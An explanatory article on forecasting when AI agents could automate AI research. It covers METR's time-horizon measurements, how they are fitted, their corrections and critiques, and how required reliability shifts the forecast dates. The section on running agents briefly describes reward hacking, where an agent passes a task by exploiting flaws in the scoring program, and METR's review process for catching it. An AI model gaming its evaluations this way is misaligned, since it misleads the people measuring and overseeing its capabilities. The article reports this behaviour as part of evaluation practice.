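# Forecasting AI research automation from the growth of task time horizons

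## What a time-horizon forecast is

A time-horizon forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to complete tasks of a given length, measured by the working time a skilled person would need. Forecasters measure the task length at which current systems succeed about half the time, calculate how fast that length has been growing, and extend the trend to the length they care about. The best-known forecasts concern tasks that would take a person a month, and people are most worried and excited about AI completing a month of AI research.

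### Agents and AI research

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and returns the result of each action so the model can act over many steps. To fix a faulty program, for example, an agent can open the files, run the program, read the error message, change a line and run the program again. It continues until it treats the job as finished or uses up its budget.

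Only part of AI research consists of tasks that a computer can score automatically. A researcher chooses a question, such as whether a change to the training method makes a model better at mathematics, then writes the code, runs the experiments, and judges what the results mean. Faulty code fails within minutes, but it can take months to discover that a question was badly chosen. This difference affects how models learn, because reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply to choosing a research direction. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) draws this contrast, citing MIT Technology Review. A forecast built on automatically scored tasks therefore applies most directly to writing code and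 running experiments, and less directly to choosing questions and judging results.

A month-long project normally needs all four. An agent that could carry one through would be doing a researcher's job for that month, where today's coding assistants speed up parts of it. The usual reason for wanting the date appears in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*: some economic models predict that automated AI research would compress many years of progress, at the current rate, into months. (METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research, is a nonprofit that tests AI systems and the source of most time-horizon measurements.)

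Some forecasters think the automation of AI research is close. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, use the term "superhuman AI researcher" for roughly the point at which a company would rather have its automated researchers and no humans than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. All of them now expect that point in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a related threshold in its safety policy. The threshold is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, provided AI plausibly accounts for the speed-up. In early November 2026, the company said in a securities filing that it might soon meet this threshold. Later that week, on 6 November, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically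 accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had apparently already crossed it.

Cotra's argument and the 2027 forecast both rely on METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's research already runs. A time-horizon forecast addresses the same question but starts from what agents can do when given a task.

### The time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed at a given rate, such as 50% for the 50% horizon or 80% for the 80% horizon. Task length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its measurements, gives essentially this definition. METR gets most of the lengths by timing professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it pays to attempt the tasks.

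Two of METR's original tasks show the range of task lengths. One is a multiple-choice question about which of the files run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. The other takes a person about eight hours. The agent gets a Python program that tests trading methods on past data and has to make it much faster, ideally thirty times faster, by writing custom code for a graphics processor while keeping every function intact.

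METR introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of models released since 2019 on 170 tasks. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Between them, the horizon of frontier models, meaning those among the most capable at their release, doubled about every seven months of calendar time. This interval is called the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues credit the underlying idea to Richard Ngo, who in 2023 proposed describing an AI system by the time experts would need to match it, and they find similar concepts in earlier work by Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra.

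Before 2025, people who wanted to extrapolate AI progress mostly relied on scores from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. These scores are hard to extrapolate because they stop at 100%. If a model scores 95%, its successor can score at most five points higher, however much better it is. Once models reach the top, researchers write a harder test, and its scores can't be compared with those from the old one. As Kwa and colleagues point out, this leaves no meaningful way to compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts a three-second question and an eight-hour program on the same scale.

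In early 2025, models beat experts on most exam-style problems but could not carry out substantive projects alone. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the post that launched the time-horizon measure, suggested that task length explained the difference. Exam questions are short tasks, and models at the time almost always succeeded on tasks under four minutes but succeeded less than a tenth of the time on tasks over about four hours.

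A time horizon can be any number of hours, but a given set of tasks can only measure horizons up to some length. When a model solves nearly every task in the set, its horizon becomes hard to measure, which is called saturation. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using at the time.

### Common misreadings

A note for METR (2026) by one of the 2025 paper's main authors describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in large part because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. An agent can also run all night without showing a long horizon.

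"Serial" means that short tasks can't be added together to reach a long horizon. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a manager could split them among a thousand people. METR counts a task as long only if nobody can trivially divide it into independent pieces. Its typical case is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

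The figure also does not cover all jobs. METR's tasks are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. Even within software, the human in the comparison is new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire, so an eight-hour horizon represents less than a day's work by an employee who knows the code. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and a score that a program can compute.

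A 50% horizon of two hours means something between being able to do half of all two-hour tasks and having an even chance on each, though people may misread it as one or the other. METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model succeeded every time on around a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even tasks shorter than the horizon may not be suitable to hand over, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, especially where errors do serious damage and are hard to spot.

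The last difficulty is specific to long horizons and matters a good deal for research. Most projects that take people months involve other people, but the tasks behind the 2026 note were all self-contained, with no back-and-forth with a human. According to the note, the data cannot settle whether an agent with a three-year horizon would replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager or someone who works entirely alone, because no task tests this. A one-month horizon is ambiguous in the same way.

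### The forecast as four choices

Anyone who turns horizons into a date has to settle four things:

- The present horizon, H₀, of the best available models.
- The doubling time, D.
- The target horizon, H*, which the forecaster takes to correspond to automating a given kind of work. Kwa and colleagues chose one work-month, which they put at about 167 hours because people do not work around the clock. Other targets are possible, and for AI research the choice is contested.
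- The reliability, such as 50% or 80%, at which to read both H₀ and H*.

If the doubling time stays constant, the horizon after a time t is H₀ × 2^(t/D). Setting this equal to H* and solving for t gives

time to crossing = D × log₂(H*/H₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the present horizon and the target, and multiplying it by D converts it into calendar time. Adding the result to the date of the present horizon gives the crossing date, when the extended trend reaches the target.

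In an invented example, the best agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the doubling time is 6 months, and the target is 160 hours. The target is 16 times the current horizon, which is four doublings, so the agents reach it in 24 months. If the forecaster instead requires an 80% success rate, and the same agent's 80% horizon is only 2 hours, the ratio becomes 80, or about 6.3 doublings, and the wait grows to 38 months. A forecaster who starts from the 10-hour figure but describes the result as dependable automation has mixed the two calculations, and the forecast is 14 months too early.

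The 2025 forecast works the same way. Going from o3's 110 minutes to the target of 167 hours takes about 6.5 doublings. At the paper's doubling time of 207 days, that takes 3.7 years and ends in late 2028. Kwa and colleagues give a central estimate of mid-2029, partly because their extrapolation follows the long-run trend and o3 lay above it.

The formula can also predict the horizon at a given date, and forecasts of that kind get tested sooner. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes one made on 14 January 2026. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of December. Cotra raised the guess to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast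 was much too low, with ten months left. METR's estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so it is hard to tell how much of the error came from the doubling time and how much from measurement noise.

METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that would take a person about a work week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a work-month is only two doublings away. With so few doublings left, the forecast date is very sensitive to whether the 40-hour figure is right, which depends on how METR times people and scores agents.

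## How a model's time horizon is measured

METR chooses a set of tasks, times people on them, runs an agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agent's success to the human times. The statistics are fairly simple, and most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and from the human times, which are mostly estimates for the longest tasks.

### Choosing the tasks

METR's first suite, Time Horizon 1.0, had 170 tasks from three sources. Kwa and colleagues took 97 from HCAST, a varied collection of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of hard machine-learning engineering problems, each eight hours long. METR wrote the other 66 so that the suite could also measure models from before 2023. Each of these is a single step of a developer's work and takes a person between one and 30 seconds.

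Tasks in the middle of the range are more like ordinary programming. In a nine-minute task, the solver repairs the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, the solver gets example files in two data formats and has to infer the conversion rules and write a script that applies them. Kwa and colleagues think tasks start to have value as separate projects when they take about an hour.

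METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced the second version in January 2026, with 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, or were easy for an agent to pass without doing the work. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

Changing the tasks lengthened GPT-5's measured horizon by 55% and shortened that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. A model's horizon therefore depends on the task suite, and figures from different suites are only roughly comparable.

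In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported on METR's TH2 tasks, which take up to 200 hours. That is longer than a work-month, the target that Kwa and colleagues could only extrapolate to in 2025. The update also includes more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

### Timing people

A human baseline is one timed attempt at a task by one of METR's paid professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. The 2025 paper used more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work.

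METR calculates a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, multiplying all n times and taking the nth root. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits data in which people's times differ by multiples, because someone who takes twice as long as usual exactly offsets someone who takes half as long.

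The mean excludes failed attempts. On HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 of the 558 baselines succeeded. If the people who failed would have needed longer than those who succeeded, the recorded task lengths are too short.

METR has no usable human time for some tasks, because nobody attempted them or nobody succeeded. A researcher then estimates how long they would take a person, sometimes with an expert's help. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the share of such tasks in version 1.1 at 29%. The share is far higher among tasks of eight hours or more, where METR had timed people on only 5 of 31 tasks in version 1.1, compared with 6 of 14 in version 1.0.

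Timing people on such long tasks would be expensive. One attempt at a 200-hour task would occupy a professional for five working weeks. The total baseline hours in the 2025 paper would cover about 12 such attempts. If people failed as often as they did on HCAST and RE-Bench, only about half of those attempts would produce a usable time.

METR examined how accurate the human times are in a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions. It compared different baselines of the same task, and compared estimates with baselines for tasks that had both. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. A task that METR estimates at 20 hours could plausibly take 5 or 80 hours.

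The choice of whom to time can matter more than this noise. In an experiment on a few of METR's own software repairs, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times, but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. This supports METR's choice to measure task length by newcomers' times, at least for predicting what agents can do.

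### Running the agent and checking for cheating

METR first tries a new model on a small development set of tasks to pick a suitable scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model with that scaffold on a separate, larger set of test tasks. METR currently makes six independent runs per task, down from about eight in the 2025 paper. Each run has a limit on time and on the amount of text the model can process.

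METR scores each run as a pass or a fail. Many tasks have only these two outcomes. For the others, METR sets a pass mark at human level. On HCAST, the pass mark is the target score that the human baseliners were trying to reach, and on RE-Bench it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases an agent either passed every run of a task or failed every run. If the runs were independent and the standard fit gave the right success rates, the share would be about 60%. An agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so adding a new task improves METR's measurement more than repeating an old one.

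Sometimes an agent passes a task without doing the work, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for suspicious runs. Several human reviewers then examine those runs and decide whether to change the score. METR also checks that the model had a large enough budget. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks or tasks need repair.

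The software used to run the model also affects the result. With version 1.1, METR moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR compared the two by running five models on the old tasks. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria, where o3's horizon was 94 minutes, compared with 78 under Inspect. METR attributes this to Vivaria's scaffold happening to get slightly better performance out of these two models. The effect is much smaller than that of changing the tasks.

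### Fitting the curve

METR now has, for each task, a human time and the share of runs that the agent passed. It fits a logistic curve to these, which is an S-shaped curve that always stays between 0 and 1:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- p is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds at the task.
- t is the task's length in human time.
- h is the agent's 50% horizon, in the same units as t.
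- β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability.

METR knows t and estimates h and β separately for each agent. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon.

The same formula is easier to read as odds:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 1. On a one-hour task, h/t is 2, so the odds of success are two to one and the agent succeeds 67% of the time. On a four-hour task, the odds are one to two and the agent succeeds 33% of the time. With the same horizon but a slope of 0.5, the curve is flatter, and the agent succeeds on 59% of one-hour tasks and 41% of four-hour tasks.

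To find h and β, METR's program searches for the values under which the agent's actual record is most probable. It maximises the following sum over all tasks:

Σ w × (S × log p + (1 − S) × log(1 − p))

Here S is the share of runs that the agent passed and w is the weight of the task. METR weights tasks because many belong to families of up to 20 similar problems, and an agent that can do one can often do the rest. The weight is 1 divided by the square root of the family's size. Each task in a family of 16 therefore has a weight of 1/4, and the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

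The fitted curve also gives the horizon at any other success rate. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

### The confidence interval

METR calculates the 95% confidence interval with a bootstrap, a method that estimates how much a result would vary if the data had come out differently. It draws task families at random from the suite with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then redraws the tasks within each family and the runs within each task in the same way, and fits the curve again to get a new horizon. METR repeats this many times (10,000 in the 2025 paper) and takes the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the interval, which often extends from half the estimated horizon to twice that estimate.

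Much of this error is common to all models, because a sample with many easy tasks or many hard ones shifts every model's horizon in the same direction. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the growth rate than in any one model's horizon.

The bootstrap accounts for uncertainty from which tasks happen to be in the suite, but not for errors in the human times, which it treats as exact, or for the possibility that a logistic curve is the wrong shape. These two omissions matter more for the newest models.

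### Saturation and the March 2026 correction

To locate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. Version 1.1 of the suite has no task over 30 hours and few that come close. It therefore has very few tasks that an agent with a horizon of 16 hours or more usually fails, so the agent's 50% point depends on how the curve extends into a range with hardly any data. METR posted its 16-hour warning on 8 May 2026, the same day as an early result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

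Estimates of long time horizons are also less reliable because there are few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many of them are guesses. For this reason, Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally.

With so little data on the longest tasks, results on even the easiest tasks can change the measured horizon. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. If the curve predicts 99.9% success and the agent achieves 90%, the fit is much worse, so the program flattens the curve to compensate. A flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which makes the horizon longer. METR demonstrated this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results to show success on every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only turned failures into successes.

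A few long tasks can have an even larger effect. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench tasks that it almost always passed and the previous model had often failed. A model may have seen public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by only 5–10%.

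An error in METR's own analysis also made every curve slightly too shallow. Until 3 March 2026, the fitting program subtracted a penalty, equal to the square of β, from a multiple of the sum it was maximising. Statisticians often use such a penalty, called regularization, to stop a model from fitting noise. Strong models pass most of the suite, so their curves start high, and flattening them made them reach 50% at longer task lengths. The penalty tended to shorten the 50% horizons of weak models, which fail most of the suite.

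The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less. These changes are well within the confidence intervals, but they show how sensitive the results had become to a mild penalty, which would hardly have mattered with enough long tasks. METR also tried about ten other curves and fitting methods, and the reasonable ones lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

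The TH2 tasks address the shortage of tasks at the top of the range. Longer tasks can provide data on both sides of a 16-hour horizon, but they cannot by themselves make the human completion times more accurate. They also increase the importance of the assumption that the relationship between human time and difficulty for an AI stays the same as tasks get longer.

### Whether longer tasks are steadily harder

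METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for an agent. In a January 2026 note, METR wrote that a more flexible curve would be better, and that it had not used one partly to keep the method easy to understand.

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested the assumption in October 2026 on METR's public data, which covers 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log t in the formula with f(log t), where f is a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces. They required only that f never falls as tasks get longer, and used the same f for all models. If METR's assumption is right, f should come out as a straight line.

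In a second version, they estimated a separate difficulty for each task, drawing on item-response theory. This method is used in standardised school tests to infer each question's difficulty and each student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The model predicts a task's difficulty from how long it takes humans, but the estimated difficulty can differ from that prediction, both for a whole family of tasks and for a single task.

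Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, and it followed close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian checked both versions by predicting results on task families left out of the fit. On average, both beat a logistic curve with one slope for all models, which was better than METR's standard method on nearly every measure. The gain came largely from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the straight line and the spline give almost the same curve.

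The study therefore revises the trend's earlier points more than its latest ones. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. The study matters for forecasts of horizons beyond 30 hours, where they see no reason to expect the straight line to continue. If tasks that take a work-month are barely harder than tasks that take a work week, a small improvement in models could raise the horizon from a week to a month. If they are much harder, the horizon could stall while models keep improving at the same rate.

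### Errors in the human times

The human times are noisy, and a task is more likely to rank among the longest if someone overestimated its length. METR therefore thinks the recorded lengths of most of its longest tasks are probably too high, which would make the horizons of the best models too long.

METR estimated the effect in two ways. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent 50% horizons by 10–15%. METR also added more noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This second method suggests that the best models' horizons should be about 30% shorter, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

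*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, LessWrong, 29 November 2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through from the tasks to the horizons and the doubling time. It also included failed attempts and tasks that no human completed. The resulting confidence intervals around the horizons were 14% wider. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, about as much as METR's noise correction lowered them.

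A systematic error matters more than random noise. If METR's baseliners were all unusually fast or all unusually slow by as much as people typically differ in speed, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, so the forecast date from the crossing-date formula would move by 1.2 doubling times.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, and the doubling time stays the same. An error changes the growth rate only if the factor differs between long and short tasks.

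The analysis could not test for one such error. METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. They would finish sooner than a typical professional, making the hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose METR recorded one-hour tasks correctly but recorded 16-hour tasks as 8 hours. If models progressed from the one-hour tasks to the 16-hour tasks, their horizon would have doubled four times, but METR would have counted three doublings. The measured doubling time would then be a third too long, and AI progress would be faster than the trend implies. Overestimating the length of long tasks would have the opposite effect. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test whether stronger people got the harder tasks.

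## Fifty percent, eighty percent and higher reliability

Measuring time horizons at a different success rate can shift the forecast date by more than a year. At success rates near 99%, the data barely constrain the date.

### What a 50% success rate means

An agent solves tasks as long as its 50% horizon half the time on average, but its chance of solving most of those individual tasks is not close to 50%. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

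This limits what retrying can do. If the agent has an even chance on each task in the mixed third, one attempt succeeds on 50% of all the tasks. Running the agent four times and keeping any correct answer raises the total to 65%, and even unlimited attempts could not raise it above 67%. If the agent had an even chance on every task, four attempts would reach 94%.

The same pattern makes the agent more consistent than one with a 50% chance of passing each run of every task. That agent would pass all four runs on only 6% of tasks, while an agent with GPT-5's pattern passes all four on 35%. Someone who knows which tasks the agent can do could therefore get dependable work from it even near its 50% horizon. Learning which tasks those are takes experience with the agent, because a task's length doesn't show which third it belongs to.

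### The half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple account of how success falls with task length. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail, calls this chance the hazard. With a constant hazard, the success rate on a task of length t is

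S(t) = 2^(−t/H₅₀)

where H₅₀ is the 50% horizon. Radioactive decay follows the same formula, with the half-life in place of H₅₀. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord suggests that long tasks are chains of steps, that failing any one step fails the task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

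To find the horizon at another success rate p, set S(t) equal to p and solve for t:

Hₚ = H₅₀ × log₂(1/p)

The logarithm is 0.32 for 80% reliability, so the 80% horizon is just under a third of the 50% horizon. For 99% it is 0.0145, so the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of nearly four hours and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes.

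### The measured ratios

If the half-life model is right, every agent's 50% horizon should be 3.1 times its 80% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, had 50% and 80% horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of about four, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The ratio was higher for later models, at 4.6 for o3 and 5.5 for GPT-5, based on METR figures relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours and 1 hour 3 minutes, a ratio of nearly 14.

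Much of that last jump came from the curve fitting. After the March 2026 correction, the 50% horizon was 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 1 hour 10 minutes, a ratio of about 10. Occasional failures on very easy tasks still flattened the curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. In METR's test without those failures, the 50% horizon was 9 hours and the 80% horizon just over 2 hours, a ratio of a little more than 4. When METR fitted one common slope for all models, the ratio was about 5 for every model. This version predicted results on held-out tasks better than any other METR tried, so 5 is probably a better estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 than 10 or 14.

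The 80% horizon itself is also uncertain. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's figures are about ten times too long. In Moss's model, tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. In one version of the analysis, the newest AI model, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, had an 80% horizon of around 110 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but about 5 minutes on tasks picked at random. METR's figure was 42 minutes.

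In the comments, a METR researcher replied that METR's method already comes close to averaging over random tasks, because the fit includes every task of a given length, easy or hard. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. The statistician guessed that Moss's model counts errors in METR's estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. Moss conceded that METR's figure does not describe tasks of average difficulty, and thought any estimate of 80% horizons currently depends heavily on prior assumptions.

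### Whether the hazard changes during a task

A ratio above 3.1 means that agents do worse on short tasks than the half-life model predicts. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard after seeing curves that Gus Hamilton had fitted to METR's data. They were Weibull curves, which have one extra parameter, k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/H₅₀)^k)

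When k is 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. The fits gave a k of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. With k at 0.6, the 50% horizon is 6.6 times the 80% horizon and nearly 1,200 times the 99% horizon. The agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than 40 seconds.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that it can't be inferred from the success curve that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. If every task has its own constant hazard, high for some tasks and low for others, then as tasks get longer, the remaining successes come increasingly from the low-hazard ones. The average success rate therefore falls more slowly than it would with a single half-life. Any logistic curve whose 50% horizon is at least four times its 80% horizon could be such a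 mixture. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

Repeated runs also test whether the hazard is constant. If it is constant within each task, four successes in a row on one task are as likely as one success on a similar task four times as long. The horizon for four straight successes should then be four times shorter than the ordinary one. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's fits to METR's data, in which it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Taken at face value, this means the hazard rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised view.

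One assumption behind that inference is that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on arithmetic chains in which each step uses the previous result. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to 48 steps. The longer prompt explained a large part of the drop. The task is artificial, but the result gives reason to doubt that success on short tasks carries over to the same work inside a month-long project. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also finds that the hazard accelerates in long runs, and advises companies to plan for shorter tasks than a constant hazard would allow.

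### From a ratio to a delay

If the 50% and 80% horizons both double every D months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length a fixed time after the 50% horizon does:

delay = D × log₂(H₅₀/H₈₀)

The same formula also applies to 99% reliability. Moss fitted a doubling time of about 4.3 months to the version 1.1 data, close to METR's own estimate for that suite. The table also shows the delays for a doubling time of seven months, the long-run figure from 2025.

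| Success rate and basis for the ratio | Ratio | Delay if D = 4.3 months | Delay if D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, half-life model | 3.1 | 7 months | 11 months |
| 80%, common slope for all models | 5 | 10 months | 16 months |
| 80%, Claude Opus 4.6, corrected | 10 | 14 months | 23 months |
| 80%, Claude Opus 4.6, first figures | 14 | 16 months | 27 months |
| 99%, half-life model | 69 | 26 months | 43 months |
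| 99%, Weibull curve with k = 0.6 | about 1,200 | 44 months | 71 months |

Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% therefore adds a delay of about ten months at the faster doubling time. For 99% reliability, the delay differs between two plausible curves by a year and a half at the faster doubling time and by more than two years at the slower one.

In Moss's forecasts, which used data up to early 2026, the delay between the 50% and 80% horizons also depends on the shape of the trend. With a constant doubling time, the 50% horizon reaches one month in September 2028. The 80% horizon does so in February 2029 for tasks of average difficulty and in October 2030 for tasks picked at random. If growth is superexponential, meaning that the doubling time keeps shrinking, the extra doublings the 80% horizon needs take less time. In Moss's quadratic version of such a trend, the delay for random tasks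 falls from 25 months to 14.

### Whether both horizons grow at the same pace

The delay stays fixed only if the two horizons grow equally fast. In the 2025 data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days. Equal growth follows from the half-life model, in which halving the hazard doubles the horizon at every success rate. The Weibull curves also suggest equal growth, since k changed little as models improved. METR calls the two trends very similar and expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

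The growing ratios are evidence against this. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the measured 50% horizon doubled 3.6 times and the 80% horizon only 2.2 times. If that difference is real and continues, the 80% horizon will take about 1.6 times as long to double as the 50% horizon, and the delay between them will grow every year. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon would have to double about 7.2 times to reach one work-month. That would take 31 months at 4.3 months per doubling, but 50 months at the slower pace.

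The evidence is fairly weak, though. METR tested the two models on different versions of its suite. Its standard curve also has only two parameters per model, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. METR explains in a note that a model that improves on long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, even if it does no worse on anything, because the curve flattens to fit the new successes. Since the common-slope fit predicts held-out results best, equal growth is still the better default on METR's tasks. Research inside companies may be different. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that 80% horizons there are far shorter than benchmark trends imply, and that OpenAI's are growing more slowly.

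### Which success rate matters for research

METR made 50% its main threshold because it is the easiest to estimate robustly. Whether 50% is enough for research depends mostly on how much effort it takes to check the work.

Suppose a task would take a researcher t hours, checking the agent's attempt takes c hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the researcher redoes every failed task, delegating takes c + (1 − p) × t hours of the researcher's time on average, ignoring the cost of running the agent. Delegating therefore saves time whenever c is less than p × t. For a 40-hour task that takes 5 hours to check, the researcher's expected time falls to 25 hours with a 50% success rate and 13 hours with an 80% success rate. If checking takes 20 hours, an agent with a 50% success rate saves no time.

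Some research is very easy to check. If the task is to make a training program run faster, a timer and a few tests show whether the agent succeeded. A company can run many attempts at once and keep the best, though retries help less than one would hope. For work like this, the 50% horizon is a reasonable guide to when agents become useful.

The calculation changes if the check misses errors. Suppose a project needs ten results, each relying on the ones before, and the reviewer catches four out of five failures. If the agent succeeds half the time, one in six of the results that pass review is wrong, and the chance that all ten are sound is 16%. At an 80% success rate that chance is 61%, and at 99% it is 98%. These numbers are invented, but the same problem occurs in ordinary research, where a subtle bug in an evaluation can make a useless method look good and people may then spend weeks building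 on it.

METR's threshold of 98% or more applies to work of this kind. METR also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so a person will need longer to fix each failure. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, also cites reliability as a reason many tasks much shorter than the measured horizons had not been automated.

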